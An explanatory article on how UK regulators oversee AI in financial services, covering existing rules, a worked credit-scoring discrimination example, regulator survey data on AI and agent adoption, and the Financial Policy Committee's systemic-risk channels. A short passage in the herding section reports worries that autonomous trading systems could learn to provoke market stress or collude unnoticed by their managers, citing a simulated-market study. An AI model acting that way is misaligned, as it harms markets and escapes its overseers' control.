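# The City of London and the regulation of AI in financial services

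## Who regulates AI in the City, and under which rules

The City of London, or Square Mile, is the historic core of London and the centre of Britain's financial industry. It covers about one square mile on the north bank of the Thames. "The City" is also shorthand for UK finance as a whole, including banks in Canary Wharf and insurers in Norwich. Newspapers use this wider sense when they call the Financial Conduct Authority "the City watchdog", as in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026). The authority's offices are in Stratford, some miles east of the Square Mile. The rules on AI apply to UK financial firms wherever they are based.

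The City of London Corporation is the local authority of the Square Mile and also promotes British finance at home and abroad. It does not authorise financial firms, write rules for them or fine them, so a bank does not need its permission to use AI to decide loan applications.

Regulating AI in the City falls mainly to the Bank of England (the Bank), the UK's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Within the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. A high-street bank therefore has two supervisors. The PRA looks at whether a bad model could lose the bank a lot of money, and the FCA looks at how the model affects the bank's customers.

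The PRA and the FCA can both make binding rules for the firms they supervise and punish breaches. The Bank makes rules for market infrastructure such as clearing houses. The FPC makes no rules for firms. It can direct the PRA and FCA to use a few tools set in legislation, such as limits on mortgage lending, but none of these concerns AI. On AI, it has to rely on recommendations to the regulators or the Treasury. The Treasury, the finance ministry, proposes legislation and decides which activities need authorisation. Only the Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party", which the Bank, PRA and FCA may then oversee directly, as the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

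Machine learning is a family of methods by which a computer program predicts or decides using patterns it finds in data, instead of rules written by a programmer. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images or computer code. A foundation model is a large model, trained on very broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) treats it as a complex type of machine learning. An AI agent is an AI system that can plan and take actions towards a goal with some independence.

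### Old rules for a new tool

The UK has no general AI statute, and its financial regulators have not written AI-specific rules. "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI," the FCA tells firms. The approach is technology-neutral, so a bank that lends unfairly breaks the same rule whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators rely on the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the PRA's statement on model risk, and the rules on operational resilience and outsourcing.

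When the FCA reviewed its mortgage rules in 2025, respondents asked for defined standards on the transparency, suitability and liability of AI-generated advice. The FCA replied that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime could already handle the risks, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025).

### One loan decision, worked through

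Suppose a high-street bank licenses a credit-scoring model from a software company and uses it to accept or refuse personal loan applications without staff involvement. The model has learned from past repayments that people with gaps in employment are more likely to miss payments, so it gives lower scores to applicants with such gaps. Women who took time out to raise children have more of these gaps. The model therefore refuses them more often than men with the same income and debts, although sex is not an input and nobody at either company intended the result.

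The **Consumer Duty** is the FCA's general standard for dealings with retail customers. Firms must offer products that suit the people they are aimed at and are worth the price, explain them in terms those people can use, and give customers the support they need. They must also act in good faith, which Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* explains as dealing honestly, fairly and openly. The bank must monitor the outcomes its customers get, including whether some groups fare worse than others, though the Duty does not oblige it to lend to anyone. Comparing refusal rates is an obvious check. The law firm Linklaters warns in *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* that coded-in assumptions can hurt one part of a firm's target market.

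The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of the business. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but they have to show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A faulty model is not enough by itself. The regime has no specific AI role, so the head of lending, the chief risk officer or the chief operations officer might be responsible for the loan model, and the bank should settle which before anything goes wrong. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that AI exposes an accountability gap here.

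The PRA issued its **model risk principles (SS1/23)** in 2023 as a supervisory statement, which sets expectations but is not itself a rule. A bank should keep an inventory of its models, including bought-in ones, rank them by risk, govern their development and use, have independent staff validate them, and have a fallback if one performs badly. Our bank would need to test the model on its own applicants and keep checking it after launch. The statement applies in full only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so a small lender may fall outside it. A model that predicts defaults well can still treat women unfairly, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

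**Operational resilience and outsourcing.** The resilience rules deal mostly with the model stopping, and much less with it being wrong. The bank must identify its important services, decide how much disruption each can tolerate and stay within that limit, so it may need another way to process applications if the vendor's system fails. Under the outsourcing rules, the bank remains responsible for the tasks it outsources. After talking to around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA reported that they found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI fitted their own risk frameworks (MLex, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026). By October 2026 it was warning of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

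The Information Commissioner's Office, not the financial regulators, enforces **data protection law**. Until recently, UK law allowed a decision this significant to be fully automated only in narrow cases, such as when the applicant had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that restriction, with effect from 5 February 2026 according to a compliance vendor's guide (GLACIS, 2026). Tighter limits apply where the bank uses sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell applicants about the decision and let them put their case, contest the result and have a person intervene. It will probably also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses.

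**Equality law.** The Equality Act 2010, which covers Great Britain, prohibits indirect discrimination. The bank would discriminate indirectly if it used a practice that looks neutral but puts people who share a protected characteristic, here sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless it could show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad debts is a legitimate aim. Proportionality would probably depend on evidence. If the model predicted defaults nearly as well without the employment gaps, the bank would struggle to defend using them.

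The bank is therefore responsible for the refusals. It answers to the FCA for its conduct, to the PRA if its model controls were poor, to the Information Commissioner for its use of data, and to a court if an applicant sues for discrimination. An applicant can also complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A senior manager may be held personally responsible. The vendor usually does not answer to the FCA, though the bank may recover some of its losses from the vendor under their contract.

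The existing rules do cover this case, as the regulators maintain, but they work well only once somebody has noticed the discrimination, which is hard to do. Each applicant sees only their own refusal. The bank holds the figures that would reveal a pattern, but it may not hold the data on sex, ethnicity or disability that it would need to look for one.

### Why the regulators prefer it this way

The FCA wants firms to be able to adapt as AI changes, and argues that detailed, prescriptive rules would restrict them. It thinks this flexibility is the best way to support UK growth and competitiveness.

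The Bank and the PRA, which Sam Woods heads, explained their approach to AI to the Chancellor on 1 April 2026 in *Letter from Sarah Breeden, Sam Woods to Chancellor* (Breeden and Woods, 2026). The letter relies heavily on what the industry has told them. Many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper by the Bank and the FCA on how their rules applied to AI saw no regulatory barriers to adopting it safely. The PRA then wrote its 2023 model risk principles to be "technology-agnostic", but deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The Bank and the PRA promise to build on those principles in 2026, using good practice that supervisors have observed, and to make AI a key topic in supervisory conversations with firms. They are also keeping the approach under review, including whether AI needs "further action or guardrails". Breeden rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that this approach amounts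 to "wait and see".

The industry's satisfaction with the current rules is evidence that they do not block adoption, but much weaker evidence that they protect customers, because the firms expressing this view would bear the cost of new rules.

### How much testing is enough?

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI, one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global systemically important banks and one for insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants supported the PRA's framework, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance.

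They were much less comfortable about how to comply. Risk departments were cautious about AI, partly because they lacked expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to show comprehensively that they met supervisors' expectations. Traditional validation depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Several participants said this would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, and suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Agents also make it harder to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the system does. SS1/23 sets no number for testing, so the bank in the loan example can't tell from it whether a thousand test applications would be enough or whether it would need a hundred thousand. It is also unclear whether the bank must be able to explain each refusal or only how the model behaves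 overall.

Firms also complained that AI suppliers often slowed purchases by not knowing what regulated firms needed in a contract. They said that impact assessments slowed deployment and that international groups had to reconcile British, American and EU requirements. The summary gives no counts, and FCA and Treasury observers were present, so it is a good guide to firms' worries but not to how many firms share each one.

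Some participants asked for examples of good and bad practice, and the FCA has since supplied some. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on its supervision and testing schemes. According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. In a speech the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, criticised firms for building tools that lacked a defined need, excluded vulnerable consumers or had overstated capabilities.

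Some lawyers were not reassured. Rundle thought the publication shed little light on what the regulator expects, while others quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predicted tougher supervision and enforcement. Both could be right, in which case firms would face closer scrutiny against a standard they know mainly through examples. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

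### The Adoption Plan and the AI Consortium

The government has approached the same problem with a focus on growth. It appointed two "AI champions" for financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. Their recommendations to the Chancellor were published on 14 July 2026 as the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The plan makes ten non-binding recommendations to regulators, government and industry, seven of them marked high priority.

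The plan first proposes that regulators consider confirming the principles-based approach and explaining more clearly how existing frameworks apply to common uses of AI, perhaps through a single support hub. It also proposes that the FCA review the advice-like answers people get from general-purpose chatbots. A bank advising a customer on a pension faces strict duties that may not apply to a chatbot producing much the same text. Grice reports that 40 per cent of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. The FCA's own Mills Review, published shortly before the plan, also considered where regulation should stop. The plan's other proposals include faster use of the critical third parties regime, a shared record of AI incidents and near misses, and standards for payments made by AI agents.

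Under a proposed voluntary assurance scheme, independent assessors would check AI suppliers against agreed standards, and regulators might accept the certificate as evidence of baseline due diligence. In the loan example, this would save the bank some duplicated work, but the bank would still be responsible for managing the risks of the model it had chosen.

The AI Consortium has even less formal power. The Bank and the FCA set it up in May 2025 to discuss AI with banks, technology companies and academics, and Breeden and the FCA's David Geale co-chair it. It cannot make rules, and its members' views should not be read as a sign of future policy, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Its four workshops cover dependence on a few AI suppliers, novel high-impact uses, the explainability of generative AI, and the spread of market stress. Breeden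 and Woods promised a report on the work during 2026. At the February 2026 meeting, members asked whether controls tailored to particular uses of AI were compatible with technology neutrality. Members of the workshop on novel uses thought that some higher-risk systems might need specific controls that firms would adopt for themselves, such as preset circuit breakers that halt the systems.

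## What surveys show about AI use in financial firms

The main source of figures on AI in UK finance is a survey of firms that the Bank and the FCA ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the latest results on 26 October 2026. Most of the firms that answered use AI, and vendors supply more than half of the systems that firms rate as most important. Very few firms let an AI agent act with broad freedom. It is less clear how far these findings apply to firms that did not answer.

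### Four rounds, four different samples

In the first round, the regulators wrote to almost 300 firms, including banks, insurers, credit brokers and investment managers, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services*. They received 106 replies and acknowledged that these were probably not statistically representative of the industry, as Connolly reported in *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning*.

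In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA approached 168 firms, and 71 replied. The Bank received replies from 51 of its 73 firms (70 per cent), and the FCA from 20 of its 95 (21 per cent), so the 2022 results are much better evidence about banks and insurers than about the smaller firms that only the FCA regulates.

The 2024 survey drew 118 replies, 50 of them from UK banks. By then the regulators were asking about AI in general, which the Bank of England defined broadly as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. The 2026 survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to Whittaker (2026) of the law firm Burges Salmon. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that it drew 196 replies, but that only 105 firms completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents.

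| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replying | 106 | 71 | 118 | 196 |
| Already using AI | – | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Using, developing or planning to use AI | 67% | 72% | 85% | – |
| Third-party share of all systems | – | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | – | 35% | 53% |

The table has two rows for adoption because the regulators changed their headline measure. In 2022 they reported that 72 per cent of respondents were using or developing machine learning, up from 67 per cent in 2019, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2022). The 58 per cent that later reports give for 2022 excludes firms still at the planning or development stage. The apparent fall from "two thirds" in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022 comes from this change of measure.

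The mix of firms that reply also affects the trend. In 2024, 95 per cent of insurers used AI, against 57 per cent of payments and market infrastructure firms. Replacing ten payments firms with ten insurers in a sample of 118 would raise the overall figure by about three percentage points, even if no firm changed its use of AI. Some of the rise from 75 to 86 per cent may therefore be due to differences in which firms replied, and the regulators caution against comparing rounds directly. It is much more certain that AI use rose, since surveys of the wider economy with quite different designs show steep rises over the same years.

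### What firms let agents do

Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year. The regulators asked how much freedom the agents had, and a firm could report more than one level:

- 80 per cent, or about 84 firms, used agents for decision support, which leaves the decision to a person.
- 46 per cent, about 48 firms, had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules.
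- 22 per cent, about 23 firms, had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2 per cent had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

Most agents did office work or wrote computer code. Only 16 per cent of firms used them for automated messages to customers, or 34 per cent including planned deployments. At most 9 per cent of firms (nine or ten) used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for any one activity involving trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. Similarly, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

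The 2 per cent figure represents two of the 105 firms, and one more such response would have raised it to 3 per cent. Even if the firms were a random sample from a large industry, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 per cent. They were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is greater. The figure supports the claim that broad autonomy was rare among these firms in mid-2026, but it is too imprecise to establish a trend.

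The 80 per cent figure for agent use also needs care, because 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the full questionnaire. If none of those 91 used agents, the share across all respondents would be 43 per cent. If every firm that used AI also used agents, it would be 86 per cent. Firms that completed the long questionnaire were probably among the heavier users of AI, which would put the share across all respondents some way below 80 per cent.

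The 2 per cent cannbe compared with the 2 per cent reported for full autonomy in the 2024 survey, because the two surveys counted different things. In 2024 the regulators counted use cases, meaning individual applications of AI, and found that 2 per cent of them made decisions fully autonomously, whereas in 2026 they counted firms. A bank with one autonomous system among a hundred would add one autonomous use case in a hundred to the 2024 measure, but would count as a whole firm in the 2026 measure. Autonomy could have grown or shrunk considerably between the two surveys without either figure showing it.

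The 2026 figure also covers only agents. Conventional models, which are not agents, can block a suspicious card payment or refuse a loan, as in the high-street bank example, with no person involved. In 2024, 55 per cent of use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making. The low figures for agents therefore do not mean that people make nearly all the decisions affecting customers.

### Vendors' systems and what firms know about them

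Third-party systems made up 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2022. Among high-materiality systems, which firms rate as highly important to their business or customers, the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent in two years.

The most striking change in the survey is the rise in the third-party share of high-materiality systems, but these systems now make up a smaller share of the total. Wraight (2026) notes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that only about 7 per cent of systems were high-materiality in 2026, compared with 16 per cent in 2024. Their absolute number still rose. For both to be true, the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, and the number of high-materiality systems from vendors must have grown by about half or more. But the number of responding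 firms grew by two thirds, which alone could account for the extra vendor systems, and the typical firm may have no more of them than before.

Firms seem to have added many minor tools. Generative AI accounted for 56 per cent of reported systems in 2026. The nearest figure for 2024 was 17 per cent for foundation models, a slightly different category. Operations and IT grew from about 22 to about 31 per cent of systems, and no other business area exceeded 11 per cent.

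A few large users also strongly affect any figure expressed as a share of systems. The ten firms with the most systems reported 43 per cent of the total, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. Each firm decides what counts as one system and whether it is highly material, so the national figure could change if a single big bank counted its systems differently.

The figures on how well firms understand their AI systems count each firm once. Only 24 per cent claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI, against 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves, and 81 per cent relied on vendor assurances and contract terms. When the regulators asked about governance difficulties, 54 per cent of respondents chose applying model risk principles to vendors' models. A high-street bank that licenses its credit-scoring model is responsible for every refusal, but on these figures it quite likely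 does not know in depth how the model works.

### Dependence on a few cloud providers

AI systems usually run on rented computers, and firms depend on very few suppliers for these. The three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In 2024 the top three accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named. For model providers, the top three's share was 44 per cent, up from 18 per cent in 2022. These percentages are based on the number of relationships or mentions, not on how much work each supplier does. A bank that runs everything on one cloud and keeps a small backup on another would count as having two relationships.

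If many firms share a supplier, its failure could become a systemic problem. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, but firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

According to Wraight, 40 per cent of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63 per cent expected to do so within one to three years. More were worried about large-scale exploitation of AI-related cyber threats, which 57 per cent rated as a high or severe risk now and 80 per cent expected to over the same period. These forecasts are the opinions of people who run the systems, and they are useful mainly for showing where firms think they are exposed.

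### Policies and monitoring

DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of respondents who completed the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share carried out periodic reviews.

The lower figures are probably more reliable. Firms were describing their own controls to their regulators, and nobody checked the answers against the systems. Firms therefore had more reason to mention a policy than to invent a weakness. If the answers are biased, the true share of these respondents that monitor their AI is probably below half.

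This matters because the existing rules work only once someone notices harm. A lender that tests its model before launch and then stops monitoring it could miss a change in who applies for loans or in how the model treats applicants, and a policy document will not reveal that change. The survey can't show how many customers such a gap has affected, because firms answered questions about their controls and customers were not asked about their outcomes.

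### Why the government finds far fewer users

In early 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that 21 per cent of businesses in finance and real estate used AI. A few months earlier, the Bank of England and the FCA had found that 75 per cent of the firms they surveyed did. Both figures can be right because the surveys covered different groups of firms.

DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* is based on 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses that have at least five employees. Of these, 407 were in finance and real estate, a group that includes estate agents and landlords as well as lenders. Within that group, 331 businesses had fewer than 50 staff and only 26 had 250 or more. Before weighting, a mortgage broker with six employees counted as much as a bank with 60,000. DSIT then weighted the results to match the real population of businesses, in which small firms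 make up an even larger share. Across all sectors, 36 per cent of large businesses used AI, compared with 14 per cent of those with five to nine staff.

The way a survey is introduced probably also affects who responds. When DSIT tested its questionnaire, some businesses that did not use AI thought the subject was irrelevant to them. DSIT rewrote the introduction to refer to advances in technology, and more people then seemed to find the survey relevant. The Bank and the FCA tell firms that their survey is about AI. This gives a small broker that does not use AI a reason to ignore it, and each such broker that does not respond raises the reported adoption rate.

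DSIT's figure also has faults. Only 9 per cent of the businesses it called completed an interview. DSIT interviewed the person in charge of technology, who may not know that colleagues are using a chatbot without permission, so the figure may undercount AI use.

Timing explains part of the remaining gap. The government repeated the survey between January and April 2026, with 3,503 interviews, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Adoption across all businesses had doubled from 16 to 32 per cent. It was 39 per cent in finance and 45 per cent in real estate, according to an analysis by the lettings company Dwelly that Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The earlier figure of 21 per cent covered finance and real estate together, so adoption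 in finance alone may not have risen from 21 to 39 per cent.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35 per cent of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, but its survey excludes finance and insurance. According to the ONS, estimates vary widely because asking senior executives whether their firm uses any AI produces higher figures than asking about particular uses or functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The UK figure was 71 per cent, about twice the ONS estimate for roughly the same year.

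*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, draws on a worldwide survey of financial firms and regulators. It describes AI as "no longer a peripheral experiment" in the industry, which agrees with the Bank and the FCA that AI use is growing. But it is a poor check on the 86 per cent figure, because it mixes countries with different rules and kinds of firm, and it too covers only institutions that chose to take part.

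The regulators' figure of 86 per cent is a better guide than the government's 39 per cent for customers of a large high-street bank, because nearly all big banks and insurers use AI, and they serve most customers. The government's figure is closer for customers of a small local broker.

### The £35bn estimate and the gains so far

Adoption rates don't measure whether firms gain financially from AI. In 2024 the City of London Corporation and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG estimated that AI could bring the sector £35bn in gains. This forecast depends on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, how much work it saves and what they do with the time. Modest changes in any of these can move the total by billions. The Corporation exists partly to promote British finance and KPMG advises companies on using AI, so both benefit from a large number. The estimate could still be right, but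 their interest in it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, but the executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. UK financial services add roughly £200bn a year to the economy, and 1.4 per cent of that is about £3bn. A £35bn gain would require finance to do far better than the average firm expects, unless the figure covers many years or a much wider set of industries.

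Financial firms report better results than businesses in general. In a Lloyds survey of more than 100 senior leaders at large UK banks, insurers, asset managers and other institutions, 59 per cent said that AI had improved productivity, up from 32 per cent in 2024, according to FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Down on AI as Productivity Surges*. Lloyds is itself a bank with a large interest in AI, and the figure does not show how large the improvements were. In the government's 2026 survey, half of the businesses using AI reported higher productivity, but they called the gain modest. Costs had fallen for 24 per cent and risen for 9 per cent, while 64 per cent had seen no immediate effect on them.

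## The Financial Policy Committee's case that AI could destabilise finance

Surveys count what firms do individually, but the FPC worries about what could happen when many of them do the same thing. A financial system can fail even if every firm manages its own risks sensibly. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the system can no longer provide services the economy needs, such as loans, payments and insurance.

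The FPC's warnings about AI often combine three separate risks. Financial firms' own AI systems could go wrong together. Criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack firms. AI companies could also disappoint their investors, which would hurt finance through share prices and debt even if no firm in the City used AI. In July 2026 the FPC treated attacks as the most immediate danger from advanced AI. It found in March and again in November that little of firms' own use of AI could yet threaten the financial system.

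The FPC first set out its reasoning in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It described four channels: shared models in lending and insurance, herding in markets, reliance on a few suppliers, and a changing cyber threat.

### Shared models in lending and insurance

If many banks build their credit models on the same open-source component, an unnoticed flaw in it could make some borrowers look safer than they are. The banks would all lend too much to those borrowers, at interest rates that are too low. None would look reckless, because their competitors would be charging similar rates. When the borrowers defaulted, the banks would lose money and cut back their lending at the same time, and people might start to doubt even banks whose models never had the flaw.

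An invented example shows how much sharing data or models matters. Ten lenders each have a 10 per cent chance of badly mispricing risk and failing. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, each lender has its own model but all ten use the same data, which has a 5 per cent chance of misleading them all. Their other errors are independent and bring each lender's total risk up to 10 per cent. In the third, all ten use the same model.

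| Invented example | Independent models | Own models, shared data | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no lender fails | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |

A supervisor who examined any one of these lenders would find the same 10 per cent risk in every case, and would see the difference only by looking at all ten. The difference matters because borrowers can go to another lender when one fails, but not when all ten fail together. In the middle column, which is probably the most realistic, all ten fail together half as often as with one shared model, but 500 million times as often as with independent models.

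The example assumes that the shared model is no better than the ten it replaces, though a specialist vendor might well build a better one. If its model had only a 2 per cent chance of failure, the expected number of failures would drop from one to 0.2, but there would still be a 2 per cent chance of all ten lenders failing together. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a joint collapse is than scattered failures.

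The FPC's historical parallel is the 2008 crisis, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced risk that they had repackaged through securitisation. The crisis is good evidence that shared errors can bring down a financial system, but weaker evidence about AI, because those errors were made without it. In 2025 the Bank of England described AI in credit risk management as still in its infancy overall, although insurers already used it widely in pricing. The survey figures on suppliers show growing dependence on vendors, but this risk depends on whether firms use the same model, or the same data, for the same kind of decision, which the figures don't measure.

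### Herding in markets

Herding means many market participants buy or sell the same things at the same time. AI could encourage it if traders used models that came from a few vendors, were trained on the same data or had converged on similar designs. The danger is greatest when traders have borrowed to invest. A fall in prices then forces some of them to sell, which pushes prices down further and forces others to sell. Each firm may be acting prudently, but none has a reason to allow for the effect of its sales on the rest. If this happened in the market for UK government bonds (gilts), it could raise borrowing costs across the economy.

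A milder version of this happened in early 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds that had borrowed to hold gilts unwound positions many of them shared. They cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19bn, or 21 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Their selling amplified the rise in yields, but the market kept working. The gilt market is therefore already exposed to this mechanism, though nobody knows how much AI would add to it.

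AI could also make markets steadier. Better risk management might leave fewer funds forced to sell, and investment managers who tailor portfolios to each client might hold a wider variety of assets. When the Bank of England spoke to high-frequency traders and hedge funds for the 2025 paper, it found that they mostly built their models in-house and that no single technique generally beat the others, which gives them less reason to converge. Many markets also have too little good data to train a model that trades by itself, and such a model may behave unpredictably in new conditions. Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC, argued in 2024 that a market of autonomous AI traders might absorb information better than today's market but be less resilient to shocks.

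The FPC also said that autonomous trading systems could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or learn to collude without their managers intending or noticing it.

### Simulated markets

Experimental evidence supports the worry about collusion. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, built a simulated market in which trading algorithms learned by trial and error which orders made money. The algorithms came to compete less aggressively and earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The study shows that collusion can arise this way, but regulators can't use it to estimate how likely collusion is in London, because the algorithms were simple, they practised over a very large number of rounds, and their market was much simpler than a real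 one.

Project Logos tests systems closer to those that firms might use. The Bank of England is working on it with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market so that researchers can learn which design features lead to herding. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the project's aims but gave no results. In late November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the work as still under way, and no findings appear to have come out since.

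Even good results from Logos should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers choose the agents, the market's rules and the news the agents receive, and any of these could produce or suppress herding. The models also change every few months. This kind of simulation is much better for comparing designs than for predicting how often real markets will crash. Researchers could use it to test, for example, whether agents with different instructions herd less than agents with identical ones.

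### Reliance on a few suppliers

If banks use models run by outside vendors for customer service or payments, an outage at one vendor could stop many banks from providing the same service on the same day. Switching suppliers may take much longer than customers can wait for an urgent payment. The FPC pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses worldwide, including some banking and payment services. That episode is better evidence than the 2008 comparison because it involved the mechanism the FPC describes, in which an error at one technology supplier disrupts many firms at once. However, the disruption was temporary and did not cause a financial crisis.

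The UK's main answer is the critical third parties regime. According to the Bank of England, the FPC recommended stronger powers over suppliers in 2021, Parliament created them in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published their rules in November 2024. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test its resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators, who previously could only press banks to manage their suppliers.

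The Treasury has so far designated four suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and finance depends on them mainly for cloud computing. In 2025 the FPC expected that companies supplying data or AI models might also become critical. In July 2026 it raised the issue of the resilience of important technology suppliers that fall below the threshold for designation.

The regime makes a shared supplier less likely to fail and should speed its recovery, but it does not give banks more suppliers to choose from. It also does little about the first channel, because it is aimed at disruption and a shared credit model could misjudge every borrower without causing an outage.

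### AI-assisted attacks on firms

In April 2025 the FPC thought AI could help both cyber-attackers and defenders, and was uncertain about the overall effect. By July 2026 it had become more worried. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that the latest models were clearly better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In the Bank's survey of perceived systemic risks for the first half of 2026, 82 per cent of respondents named cyber-attack among their top five risks, and they answered before the newest models came out.

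The institute's tests had no active defenders, as the Bank of England acknowledged, so they did not show that AI could reliably break into a well-protected bank. But the FPC's argument also rests on the risks of fixing software. AI helps defenders find many more flaws. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 Firefox bugs in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. Banks and their suppliers have to test and install many more fixes, more quickly, and a rushed fix can cause an outage.

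The FPC sketched three scenarios. In the best, defenders stay ahead and the main burden is constant repair work. In the middle one, large firms cope, but smaller suppliers that many of them share become weak points. In the worst, capabilities spread quickly to attackers, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows, and several firms or suppliers suffer at once. The FPC attached no probabilities to these scenarios, which are useful for planning but not for judging which outcome is most likely.

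In *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum at Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether large firms should have to keep completely separate back-up systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. She also raised the possibility of one bank taking over another's basic functions during an emergency, as Ukraine arranged in 2022. Measures like these would help after any serious outage, whether or not AI had caused it, which makes them easier to justify while the threat is so uncertain.

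### Exposure to AI companies through shares and debt

The financial exposure is the easiest of the three risks to measure. According to the Bank of England, the S&P 500 index of large American companies makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, and AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022. On those figures, AI companies in the index account for roughly a quarter of the world's share value.

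Bank staff worked through a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI profits. US share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of that coming from more expensive credit and a little over a third from lower share prices. The staff judged that UK banks could withstand this, because they had already come through stress tests that covered damage on this scale. In the scenario, however, the markets for US and UK government bonds work normally, and the Bank accepts that the consequences could be worse if those markets came under strain.

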